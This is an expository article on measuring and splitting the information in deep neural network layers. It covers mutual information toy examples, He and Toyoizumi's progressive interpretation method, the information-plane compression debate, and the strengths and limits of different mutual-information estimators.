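# Splitting the information in a deep network into separable parts

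## What it means to split the information in a network

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the activations of the layer before. Splitting the information in a network means dividing a layer's activations, or a code derived from them, into parts and measuring how much information each part carries about the input or the right answer.

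Anyone who runs a network can read its activations, but a layer may have thousands of them, and their values alone don't show which ones hold an object's colour, its shape or a blend of the two. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, helps because its quantities apply equally to pixels, neurons and labels, whatever calculation links them.

The theory uses random variables, three of which matter here. The input X is random because each example is drawn at random from a large collection. The label Z is the correct answer for that example. The representation Y is the set of activations in some layer, and it varies with X even if the network always produces the same activations for the same input. A part of Y can be a single neuron, a group of neurons, a direction in the space of activations, or a separate code.

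### The basic quantities

In a simple example, each object is red or blue and is a ball or a cube, with a separate fair coin flip deciding each property. The colour bit C is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and the shape bit S is 1 for a ball and 0 for a cube. The network receives a picture X of one object, and the pictures differ only in the object's colour and shape.

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it. It is defined as H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the probability of each value. The colour bit has an entropy of 1 bit, and the whole picture, with its four equally likely objects, has 2 bits. If three objects in four were red, the entropy of colour would drop to 0.81 bits, since "red" would be a good guess. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

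Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains after learning B. It is symmetric and also equals H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B), where H(A,B) is the entropy of the pair. A unit that copies the colour bit perfectly carries 1 bit about colour. A unit that copies it wrongly one time in ten leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits. Two variables are independent exactly when their mutual information is zero, as with the colour and shape of an object from this box.

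A layer of two units can store these two bits in different ways. In the tidiest arrangement, the first unit holds C and the second holds S. A linear layer might instead put the sum C + S in one unit and the difference C − S in the other. The sum is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so it has 1.5 bits of entropy. Once the colour is known, 1 bit of entropy remains, so the sum carries half a bit about colour. The difference also carries half a bit about colour. The two units are no longer independent. They share 1 bit of information, because the sum is odd exactly when the difference is odd.

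A more thorough scramble uses exclusive-or (XOR), the operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Let the first unit hold S and the second hold C XOR S. The first unit carries no information about colour, because colour and shape come from separate coins. The second carries none either, because it is 0 for red balls and 1 for red cubes, and the reverse for blue objects, so it is 0 half the time whatever the colour. But the XOR of the two units gives the colour exactly, so together they carry one bit about colour that neither carries alone.

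| What the two units hold | Bits about colour, unit 1 | Bits about colour, unit 2 | Bits about colour, both together | Bits the units share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour; shape | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum; difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape; colour XOR shape | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three codes carry the full 2 bits about the picture, and a later layer could recover both properties from any of them. They differ only in how the information is distributed across the units, so a layer's total information is not enough to distinguish them, and describing a split takes more than one number per layer. The table also shows that independence does not guarantee a separate unit for colour, since the XOR code has perfectly independent units but none for colour. If the task were to report whether exactly one of the two bits is 1, the XOR code would be the tidy one, because one of its units holds the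 answer, and the first code would be the scrambled one.

Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|D) = H(A|D) − H(A|B,D), measures how much information B adds about A when D is already known. In the XOR code, the second unit carries 0 bits about colour on its own and 1 bit given the first. Conditioning can also reduce the information. If two units both copy the colour, each carries 1 bit about it alone and 0 bits given the other.

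The chain rule builds a total out of such steps: I(Y₁,Y₂;Z) = I(Y₁;Z) + I(Y₂;Z|Y₁). The terms always add up to the total, but the share each unit gets can depend on the order in which the units are added. If both units copy the colour, the first one in the sum gets the whole bit, while under the XOR code the last one does. In both cases the split reflects the order of the calculation and nothing about the network. The order makes no difference when the parts are independent of each other and do not combine as in the XOR code. Much of the work on splitting tries to reach that condition or to cope without it.

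With more than two parts, testing every pair can miss dependence. Total correlation is the sum of the parts' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero only if all the parts are jointly independent. Suppose three units hold C, S and C XOR S. Every pair is independent, but any two units determine the third. The separate entropies add up to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit.

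The last tool is the data processing inequality. If the network's output depends on the input only through Y, then the output cannot carry more information about the input than Y does. Processing can lose information or rearrange it but cannot restore it. For example, the faulty unit carries 0.53 bits about colour. If a unit in the next layer copies it, again with one error in ten, the second copy carries 0.32 bits about the original colour. No layer that receives only the faulty unit's output could carry more than 0.53 bits. By the same rule, a layer that receives only the picture cannot carry more information about the label than the picture does.

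He and Toyoizumi (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Progressive Framework for Interpretation*, use this inequality to work out what information an explanation of a network would have to track. If the output is a yes or a no with equal probability, one bit from the input is enough to determine it, and a full explanation tracks that bit from input to output. The explanation can go layer by layer, provided all the information that reaches the output passes through each layer. A connection that skips a layer breaks this condition.

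### Parts that someone makes and parts that are already there

There are two ways to split the information in a network. One is to construct parts that are nearly independent. The other is to take the parts the network already has, such as its neurons, and work out what information each part holds alone, what the parts share, and what is available only from several parts together.

He and Toyoizumi, who work at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan, take the constructive approach. Their network learns tasks one after another. It first learns a code, Y₁, for the first task, then a second code, the remainder Y_else, which must supply whatever Y₁ lacks for rebuilding the input. An information bottleneck, which penalizes every bit a code carries, discourages the second code from repeating what Y₁ holds. When a new task arrives, they measure how much the solution draws from each code. In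 the toy example, if the first task is to name the colour, the remainder should hold the shape, and a later task about red balls should draw on both.

He and Toyoizumi want the parts to be independent so that credit can be assigned among them. In *Progressive Interpretation Synthesis* (2023), the journal version of the work, they explain that redundant parts make this assignment arbitrary, because the network could solve the same task equally well from different parts. They argue that when the parts are independent, each piece of needed information is in only one of them.

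The toy example shows that this is only nearly right. Let Y₁ be the colour. The remainder could be either S or C XOR S. Each is 1 bit, is independent of Y₁, and supplies the information missing from Y₁, so there is no reason to prefer S in terms of information alone. But with the XOR remainder, a later task that depends only on shape would need the bit from each part, and the resulting explanation would list colour among the things the network needs to recognise a ball. Real networks may well learn the plain shape code more easily, but that would be because of their design and training, not the information in the code. He and Toyoizumi concede that joint information between the existing parts and a future task can remain, and can make the explanation worse.

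Properties may also be correlated in the world itself. He and Toyoizumi consider what would happen if every ball in a collection became red. The codes for colour and shape would work as before, but they would now overlap, and a new task could use either one to get the shared information. In the toy example, if all balls are red and cubes are still half red and half blue, colour and shape share 0.31 bits. A method that required independent parts would have to put those 0.31 bits in one of them or lose them.

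Constructed parts suit someone who can choose how the network represents things, or who is willing to study a new code in place of the original activations. They don't directly answer questions about particular neurons or attention heads (the components of a language model that move information between words). Those questions require analyzing the parts already in the network, which weren't designed to be independent and usually aren't. The analysis therefore has to separate information that only one part carries from information that several parts repeat and information that appears only in combination, which is the purpose of partial information decomposition (PID).

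That approach leaves the network as it is, but He and Toyoizumi point out that the number of pieces in such a decomposition grows combinatorially with the number of neurons. Their own scheme adds one part per task, but the parts depend on the order in which the network received the tasks.

It is also easy to read too much into the results of an account over given parts. In *Translating Measures onto Mechanisms*, Rebbin, Down and colleagues (2025) review these measures in neuroscience, where their use has spread fast, and warn that claims about what redundant and jointly held information does in the brain often go further than their arguments support. In the XOR code, for example, the two units jointly carry the colour whether or not any later layer combines them. The measure describes the statistics of the activations, and showing that the network uses the colour takes a different kind of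 evidence.

Whether researchers construct the parts or find them already in the network is a separate question from whether they do the work during training or afterwards. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026), a paper on networks that process images as a grid of patches, contrasts bottlenecks added to a finished network with bottlenecks present during training. It uses the second kind, limiting what the patches can pass to one another. Researchers can also construct parts after training. For example, they can undo the sum-and-difference code by taking half the sum of the two units to get the colour and half their difference (the first minus the second) to get the shape.

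### The choices, in order

A person who sets out to split a network's information has four decisions to make, and each one limits the next.

1. Which variables? This means a collection of inputs, a layer, and a target that the information is about. The collection matters more than it may seem. In a box of red objects only, colour has zero entropy, and every part of every network carries zero bits about it.
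2. Which parts? They may be codes for tasks, subspaces, single neurons or attention heads. He and Toyoizumi argue for coarse parts by analogy with a gas, which physicists describe by temperature and pressure without following each particle. Too coarse a part hides the arrangement, though. A single part that contains both units of the toy gives the same answer for all three codes.
3. Which measure? The information between a part and the label is the obvious candidate, and for colour in the XOR code it returns zero for both units, though the task needs both. The alternative is to measure how much of each part a successful solution has to keep, and that gives 1 bit for each. The measure must also be one that somebody can estimate from a finite number of examples.
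4. Which check? For constructed parts the first test is whether they really are separate: look for colour in the part that was supposed to exclude it. Then comes the question of use, which calls for changing a part and watching the output.

### Where the phrases come from

The expression "information map splitting" dates back at least to January 2021, when He and Toyoizumi used it in their abstract and section headings. In that paper, a "map" mostly means a piece of the representation, so splitting the map means dividing the code for an object into the part that serves a known task and the part that does not. In the 2023 version, they usually call such a piece a "partition" and include a section on "information partition splitting", but they still use "information maps" in places.

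In its wider and more useful sense, an information map lists how much information each part carries and what that information is about. In the tidy toy code, the first unit carries 1 bit about colour and 0 about shape, and the second carries 0 about colour and 1 about shape. The labels matter as much as the amounts. He and Toyoizumi give the example of a coin toss, which produces one bit that means nothing to people until they learn that it decides a lottery. They take their labels from the tasks the network has already learned, and call the resulting list of amounts "meta-information".

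The same words have an older use in brain imaging, where the map is a picture. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, a review, describes the searchlight method of Kriegeskorte and colleagues. The method takes a small sphere around one voxel (a three-dimensional pixel of the scan), trains a classifier to predict the experimental condition from the activity inside the sphere, and assigns the classifier's accuracy to that voxel. Repeating this across the brain produces what the review calls a multivariate information map, whose values are accuracies rather than bits.

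Research on image classifiers has produced pictures of this sort that are measured in bits. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, keep a trained network's weights fixed and add noise to the activations of one layer that preserves the layout of the image. They adjust the noise at each location to let through as little information as possible while the network still gives the right class. They then add up the remaining information at each location and scale the result to the size of the image. In one example, the resulting picture reaches 3 bits per pixel on the faces of some monkeys and stays near zero on a tree. Schulz and colleagues call this a heatmap. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, use the word "map" for two pictures they make by comparing a classifier's outputs with and without each pixel.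 Their information gain map shows how informative each pixel is, and their pointwise mutual information map shows how much it supports a particular class.

A heat map of this kind divides up the area of a single image, whereas splitting divides up the network's representation and gives averages over many inputs. The two can disagree without either being wrong. The network can do without a region that has zero bits in the map of Schulz and colleagues, but they note that it may still use that region when there is no noise. If two patches of a picture both show that the object is red, noise can cover either one without changing the answer. The map may then give a low score to a patch from which the network ordinarily takes the colour.

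## Getting information values that are finite and can be estimated

The units in the toy example held a bit or a small whole number, so counting outcomes was enough to measure their information. Units in actual networks hold real numbers, and the obvious measure, the mutual information I(X;Y) between the input and a layer, is then usually infinite or a constant that doesn't depend on what the network learned.

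### Why the obvious measurement fails

If a unit's activation is fully determined by the input and equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, its exact value carries infinitely many bits of information about the input. Knowing which of 10 equal intervals the activation falls in gives log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. With 1,000 intervals this rises to about 10 bits, and with a million to about 20. Each further decimal place adds another 3.3 bits, and the exact value has infinitely many decimal places.

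*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that I(X;Y) is infinite for almost every choice of weights when the inputs are continuous and the units use common activation functions (fixed curves, such as tanh, that units apply to their summed inputs). Making the layer narrow doesn't make it finite, because a network without randomness can encode the whole input in very fine variations of a few activations, as *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out.

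Treating a dataset's N examples as the only possible inputs makes I(X;Y), the information the activations carry about the input, finite. But two different examples almost never produce exactly the same activations, so the activations identify the example and I(X;Y) equals the entropy of the dataset. For 10,000 equally likely images, that is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, at both the first and last layers, before and after training. The information about the label, I(Y;Z), is always finite because it cannot exceed the label's entropy. But it isn't useful on a finite dataset either, because activations that identify the example contain all the information the example has about its label, even in an untrained network.

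This also makes I(X;Y) unsuitable as a penalty during training, which is how the information bottleneck uses it. The penalty is either infinite or flat over whole regions of weights, and where it is flat, gradient descent has no direction to move in. Amjad and Geiger conclude that the bottleneck methods that do work succeed because of noise in the network, a decision rule at its output, or a better-behaved objective in place of the original.

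### The information-plane dispute

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) estimated information values that changed during training, and started a debate that continues today. They plotted each layer as a point on a chart called the information plane, with the layer's information about the input on one axis and its information about the label on the other, and followed the points through training. Their tiny network took 12 binary inputs, which allowed 4,096 possible patterns, and gave a yes-or-no answer through tanh layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2. To estimate the information, they divided each unit's range into 30 bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred.

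The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase. For most of the remaining training they lost information about the input, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called compression. They attributed compression to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which trains on small random batches, and believed that compression was largely why deep networks did not overfit.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same result. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression disappeared. They also used a different estimator on a larger network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. That network compressed with tanh, but with ReLU only its final layer did.

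When a single tanh unit has a small weight, all its activations stay near zero and land in a few central bins. As the weight grows, the activations spread out and the binned information rises. Once the weight is very large, nearly every input drives the unit to −1 or 1, so only the two end bins are in use and the binned information falls to about 1 bit. This fall comes from the shape of tanh together with the choice of bins. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading as the weight grows.

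Saxe and colleagues also challenged the other claims. Training on the full dataset at once, which removes the jitter, gave about the same compression. Some networks generalised without compressing, and others did the reverse. In the theory's favour, when part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers did lose information about that part. However, this happened while they were learning the task, not in a separate phase, and their total information about the input could rise throughout.

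Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned values had been measuring clustering. When they repeated the calculation with smaller and smaller bins, the curves flattened towards 12 bits, the entropy of the 4,096 patterns. With coarser bins, the value is high when the examples are scattered over many bins and low when they crowd into a few. During training, examples of the same class move together, so the binned value drops. This clustering is real, but it depends on the distances between activations, and mutual information does not. Reversibly stretching or bending a layer leaves mutual information unchanged but can change a binned value a great deal.

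They also trained the small network with a constraint on its weights that prevented tight clusters. Compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, the error on test data began to rise late in training while two of the layers were still compressing. One pair of networks isn't enough to determine whether compression helps, but these results fit poorly with the idea that compression prevents overfitting.

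*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) is a review that compares twenty studies. Some found compression, some didn't, and several found it only under certain conditions. Six of them, including a later one that Schwartz-Ziv himself co-authored, denied that compression causes good generalisation. Geiger judged the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for it.

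Finite values on an information plane generally require an extra modelling choice, such as bins or noise. This is no longer disputed, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) presents it as standard material. The claim about the label has held up better than the one about compression. In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) assume slightly noisy activations from the start and show that minimising the usual classification loss implies maximising the information that the last layer before the decision carries about the category.

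In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) tested for compression in networks whose information is finite. They trained 375 networks with hidden units that output only 0 or 1, and kept the layers small enough to measure the information. In a large majority of the experiments, information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. However, in the runs they plot, the peak came at the first pass through the data, when the units were still producing random patterns, which weakens the evidence for a second phase.

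They then compared the final amount of information with accuracy, across different strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Of the 19 combinations of dataset, design and layer, more compression went with significantly worse accuracy in twelve, with better accuracy in four, and showed no clear relation in three. Two of the twelve involve layers slightly too wide for trustworthy estimates, but without them worse accuracy would still be the most common result. A layer can hold less information because it has dropped irrelevant detail or because it has failed to learn the task, and the total doesn't distinguish the two.

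### Adding noise to the activations

Each remedy limits how precisely an activation can be read, and the most direct one is adding noise. If a unit's activations follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and the network adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, the unit carries ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.01) = 3.3 bits. Reducing the noise's standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. Schulz and colleagues also add noise, which is why their heatmaps have values in bits.

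Goldfeld and colleagues added the noise to every hidden unit both during and after training, so it was part of the network they measured. Small amounts barely affected accuracy. A network without noise made 50 errors on the MNIST validation images, while networks with noise of 0.05 and 0.1 made 50 and 51. Errors rose to 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5.

To estimate I(X;Y), they run the dataset through the network, record a layer's activations just before the noise is added, and place a bell curve with the noise's known width on each recorded point. The entropy of the resulting mixture approximates the entropy of the layer. They then run a single input through the network many times to estimate the layer's entropy when the input is fixed, average this over inputs, and subtract the average from the layer's entropy. The method is sound but needs many samples. For a 10% error in the 12-input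 network, their theorem requires 4 billion samples. In practice 4 million were enough, but the number required grows exponentially with the number of units.

It is easier to leave the network unchanged and assume noise only in the calculation. Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018) did this in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, and conceded that the choice of noise is "somewhat arbitrary". If we multiply all the weights into a linear layer by ten and divide the weights out of it by ten, the network computes the same function, but the layer's activations are ten times larger relative to the assumed noise, and each unit appears to carry up to 3.3 bits more. Saxe and colleagues made this objection to both binning and assumed noise. When the noise is part of the network, the increase is real, because larger activations get through to the next layer more reliably.

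### Quantising the activations during training

A network can instead compute with a few activation levels. Five neurons with eight levels each have 8⁵ = 32,768 joint states, so they can hold at most 15 bits.

Here the next layer receives only the rounded values, a difference from binning that Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) stress in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*. Because the rounding is part of the network, the information is well defined and the data processing inequality holds from one layer to the next. Binning applied afterwards discards fine detail that a later layer still receives, so that layer can seem to hold more information than the one before it.

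A step function has zero slope almost everywhere, which would block the gradient during training. Nothnagel and Geiger therefore compute each activation with the step function but pass the gradient through unchanged when the unit's summed input is between −1 and 1, and block it otherwise.

The method works only on networks trained this way, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary network that already exists. It can also require too many samples. Nothnagel and Geiger use the rule that a layer with k possible states needs roughly k²/(log₂ k)² samples. About 800 samples are enough for seven binary neurons and 10,000 for ten. The 15-bit layer would need nearly 5 million if it used all its states. They also apply the rule to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), which uses 8 bits for each activation. At that precision, a layer of just eight neurons has about 10¹⁹ states and would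 need about 10³⁵ samples. Fewer samples will do if a layer uses only a small fraction of its states, as it may, but nobody knows the fraction in advance.

### Counting only what a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit whoever reads the activations and leave the activations as they are. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, or readers, for instance all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty about the label is the smallest average of −log₂ f(z|y) that any reader f in the family achieves, where f(z|y) is the probability the reader gives to the correct label z after seeing the activations y. Usable information is the drop in uncertainty when the reader gets to see the activations:

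I_V(Y→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|Y).

If V contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If the readers are linear and predict a number with a fixed Gaussian spread, it is proportional to R², the share of variance that the prediction explains.

A layer can hold all the information about a variable in Shannon's sense and almost none that is usable. Suppose a network encrypts the colour of each object with a public-key scheme such as RSA, mixing in a long random number so that no two messages look alike, and a layer holds the encrypted message. Each message is consistent with only one colour, which someone with unlimited computing power could work out, so the layer carries 1 bit about colour in Shannon's sense. A reader of any practical size can only guess, so the usable information is close to 0. If the next layer decrypts the message, Shannon's information stays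 at 1 bit, but the usable information rises from close to 0 to 1 bit. Processing can therefore increase usable information, which violates the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues make this point using encrypted text.

The effect doesn't require cryptography. Linear readers get 0 bits about colour from the toy example's XOR code and the whole bit from its sum-and-difference code. So usable information distinguishes two codes with the same total information, if the reader is suitably limited.

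Usable information also depends on which variable is being predicted from which. Predicting the encrypted message's contents from the message is hard, while encrypting known contents is easy. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds a conditional version, which measures how much usable information a representation adds when another variable is already known. This is the natural way to test whether one part of a split repeats another.

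An advantage of measuring information relative to a family of predictors is that it can be estimated by training a predictor from that family and measuring its loss. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times the data halves it, provided the family isn't too rich. The drawback is that each value depends on the family chosen, and a low value may only mean that the predictors were too weak.

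Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, scaled this kind of measure to nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They measured how well a linear reader could rebuild the patch of data entering a layer from the activations leaving it. In seven of the nine classifiers, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position, R² was close to 1.0 for the first layer and between 0.1 and 0.4 for the last. Larger readers recovered more, so these values are lower bounds. They repeated the measurement with random weights to find how much of the loss came from the layer's design alone. In toy cases where they could calculate the true information, ranking codes by how much the best possible reader recovered gave almost the same order as ranking them by the true information. The match was less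 close for restricted readers.

### How the estimators compare

Noise or rounding makes Shannon's information finite, but researchers still have to estimate it from samples. Direct counting, which puts observed frequencies into the entropy formulas, fails once the states outnumber the samples. Nothnagel and Geiger drew 1,000 samples from up to 20 independent binary units. With fair coin flips, the true entropy at 20 units is 20 bits, but the estimate can't exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The estimate was already too low at seven or eight units.

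By contrast, direct counting overestimates information about a label. Almost every pattern of the 20 units occurs only once among those 1,000 samples, so if each sample gets a random label, red or blue, each pattern appears to determine its label. Direct counting then gives an estimate of nearly 1 bit, although the true value is 0.

Nearest-neighbour estimators use distances between samples instead of bins. Broadly, if samples that are close in Y also tend to be close in the other variable, the two variables share information. Variational estimators train a neural network, called the critic, to tell genuine pairs from shuffled ones. The better the critic does this, the more information the two variables must share, and its score gives a lower bound on that information. Diffusion-based estimators train a network to remove noise from one variable, with and without access to the other, and calculate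 the information from how much the result changes.

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested all three kinds on data whose mutual information is known, and found that none was best overall. Some of the data consisted of pairs of random images from the same class. If the classes are easy to tell apart, the only information the two images share is their class, which is 2.3 nats for ten equally common classes.

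Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate in low dimensions and needed the least compute. On image features reduced to 16 dimensions, the nearest-neighbour method KSG was never off by more than 0.01 nats, but another detected none of the information. Neither finished in the time allowed on 512 dimensions.

Variational estimators were accurate to within 0.05 nats even with all 512 dimensions, but only because another network had already extracted the features. On raw MNIST pixels, one variational method was off by 1.36 nats out of 2.3. Variational estimators are also less reliable when the true information is large. Estimates from one popular version, InfoNCE, can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, and Xu and colleagues note that the variance of another grows exponentially with the true value.

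Diffusion-based estimators recovered more than the other estimators when the true amount of information was large. With 128 nats spread over 64 dimensions, one recovered about 100 nats for bell-shaped data and between 50 and 82 for other shapes. They need the most samples, and with too few they tend to overestimate. On the 16-dimensional features, one version gave an estimate of about 4 nats when the true value was 0.

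| Estimator | Typical error | Samples | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | Entropy too low, label information too high | About k²/(log₂ k)² for k states | Seven to ten binary units with common datasets |
| Nearest-neighbour | Too low when information is large | Works with small samples | Low; 16 in the best case above |
| Variational bound | Too low when information is large; can vary widely | About 500 if information is low | Hundreds, after feature extraction |
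| Diffusion-based | Too high with few samples | The most | High, but unstable at 512 in one test |

Some of this is unavoidable with any estimator. Observing each of N equally likely states even once takes at least N samples, so a method that assumes nothing about the data can't measure more than about log₂ N bits from N samples. Measuring 20 bits would take about a million samples. Stronger assumptions help when they are true. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, 2025) shows that neural estimators can be reliable with high-dimensional variables if the dependence between them runs through a few hidden dimensions, because the number of samples needed then depends on those few dimensions.

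### Rules for choosing

1. If the question is about a label and the network already exists, start with usable information. Use a linear reader and a somewhat larger one, measure on examples the readers did not train on, and state which readers they were.
2. If Shannon's quantities are essential, as they are for most decompositions into unique and shared information, use a network with few neurons per layer and quantise it during training. Work out the number of states before collecting data.
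3. If the activations must stay continuous, build the noise into the network and repeat the measurement at several noise levels. A conclusion that holds at only one level is about the noise.
4. Reduce the dimension before estimating. Foresti and colleagues found that this helps neural estimators too. For the few dimensions that remain, try a nearest-neighbour method first.
5. Compare every value with log₂ N. If a layer's information sits close to it, the estimator has probably run out of samples. Doubling the sample is a good test, since a sound estimate barely moves.
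6. Shuffle the labels and estimate again. The answer should be close to zero, and anything above that is bias.
7. Don't compare values from different estimators. Geiger's review gives this warning about information planes, and it applies just as much to two parts of one network if somebody measured them with different bins, noise or readers.

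## Separating what a known task uses from the rest

In He and Toyoizumi's simplest experiment, which uses MNIST, the first task is to name the digit. They build the parts in three steps.

1. Train a network on the first task and take its code, Y₁. On MNIST the network gives each of the ten digits a probability, and Y₁ is one digit drawn at random from those probabilities. The draw matters because the exact probabilities could carry details of the handwriting. This network names 98.15% of the test digits correctly.
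2. Freeze the network, so that Y₁ stops changing.
3. Train a second network to produce the remainder, Y_else, and a decoder to rebuild the image from Y₁ and Y_else together. An information bottleneck puts a price on every bit in Y_else, while the decoder gets Y₁ for free.

A remainder that repeated the digit would be penalized for carrying information the decoder already had. When a later task arrives, He and Toyoizumi split off the part of the remainder that the task needs, freeze that part too, and train a new remainder.

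### Why the bottleneck removes overlap

Step 3 maximises

I(Y₁,Y_else;X) − γ I(Y_else;X),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the price of a bit. He and Toyoizumi justify this in words, but the chain rule makes the argument exact if the noise in the two codes is independent. It splits the information in the two codes into what Y₁ holds and what the remainder adds:

I(Y₁,Y_else;X) = I(Y₁;X) + I(Y_else;X|Y₁).

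It also gives two ways to write the information that Y_else has about X and Y₁ together:

I(Y_else;X) + I(Y_else;Y₁|X) = I(Y_else;Y₁) + I(Y_else;X|Y₁).

For any one input, only noise varies in the two codes. If the noise is independent, I(Y_else;Y₁|X) is zero, and the penalised quantity I(Y_else;X) is the sum of the overlap and the new information. The objective then becomes

I(Y₁;X) + (1−γ) I(Y_else;X|Y₁) − γ I(Y_else;Y₁).

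The term I(Y₁;X) is constant because Y₁ is frozen. Each new bit in the remainder adds 1−γ to the score, and each repeated bit subtracts γ. Overlap would not lower the score if γ were 0, and new information would not raise it if γ were 1.

In the earlier example of red and blue balls and cubes, with the colour in Y₁ and γ at 0.1, a remainder that holds only the shape scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 bits. One that holds both shape and colour scores 1.8 bits, and an empty one scores 1 bit. The XOR remainder also scores 1.9 bits and would pass the same tests of separation.

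When properties are correlated, the remainder with the best score can differ from the plain property that a person would name. In the earlier example, where all balls are red and half the cubes are blue, a plain shape code repeats 0.31 bits about colour. The remainder can avoid this repetition by giving the true shape for red objects, two thirds of which are balls, and giving "ball" at random two times out of three for blue objects, which are all cubes. Its value is then independent of colour, and the decoder loses nothing, because Y₁ shows which objects are blue and all of those are cubes.

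The condition about noise may not hold exactly on MNIST. He and Toyoizumi also feed the predicted digit into the network that produces the remainder, because this helps to keep the digit out of the remainder. If they feed in the randomly drawn digit, the two codes share some noise, and the objective gains a term, +γ I(Y_else;Y₁|X), that cancels the penalty for repeating the outcome of the draw. This term is small if the digit network nearly always gives one digit a probability close to 1.

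### The loss and the codes

Computing these information values exactly is impractical for images, so He and Toyoizumi minimise a variational loss, which replaces each value with a bound:

L = E[−log q(X|Y₁,Y_else)] + γ E[KL(p(Y_else|X) ‖ r(Y_else))].

Here q is the probability the decoder gives to the true image, p is the distribution of the remainder for one image, and r is a reference distribution called the prior. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. A better decoder lowers the first term, which raises a lower bound on I(Y₁,Y_else;X). The average divergence in the other term is at least I(Y_else;X), so the loss may penalize more information than the remainder contains, but never less.

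In practice they replace −log q with the squared error of each pixel. Pixel error is not measured in bits or nats, so the absolute size of γ has no meaning, as they point out. They set γ to 0.0004 on MNIST and 0.008 on coloured scenes, and neither value is the penalty per bit that γ represents in the derivation.

The MNIST remainder is a Gaussian code with 64 units. For each image, the network gives every unit a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then draws the unit's activation from that Gaussian. The prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each unit's penalty is its KL divergence from the prior, ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. A unit that matches the prior for every image has zero penalty and carries no information about the image. A unit with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a penalty of 2.3 nats.

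For the coloured scenes, the remainder has 64 binary units, and the network sets the probability that each one is 1. A plain random draw would block the gradient, so He and Toyoizumi use the Gumbel-softmax method, which adds random noise to the log-odds of a 1, divides by a number called the temperature, and squashes the result to between 0 and 1. The values vary smoothly at high temperatures and become almost exactly 0 or 1, with the right probabilities, as the temperature approaches zero. They lower the temperature several times during training, which they found helps the network converge. Binary units also make the information easier to calculate, and they limit the remainder to 64 bits even when γ is 0.

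Training can start with γ at zero and add the penalty later. He and Toyoizumi took this idea from the two training phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed to see, but adding the penalty later can help whether or not those phases exist.

### What a higher price loses

The coloured scenes come from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, eight colours and two materials. He and Toyoizumi first train codes for each object's position, colour and material, then freeze them. The remainder should then hold size and shape. Since CLEVR records every object's true properties, they can check how much information about each property the remainder contains.

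He and Toyoizumi tried seven values of γ from 0 to 1. As γ rose, the remainder held less information about position, colour and material, as intended, but it also lost a little about shape and size. The rebuilt objects looked more and more generic, and at a γ of 1 the decoder filled in parts of objects that other objects had hidden. They judged values up to 0.02 usable and chose 0.008, which kept more information about shape and size for later tasks. They concede that the method has to trade clean separation against performance.

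At the value they chose, the decoder tended to blur cubes and cylinders into each other. They suspect that this is why two later tasks, which involved red cubes and cylinders on the right, had the lowest accuracy, at about 95%. They show only two rebuilt objects as visual evidence, so this explanation is plausible but not established. It does fit the loss function, because pixel error favours features that change many pixels, whether or not a later task will need them, and a cube and a cylinder of the same size and colour differ in relatively few.

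### Testing the split

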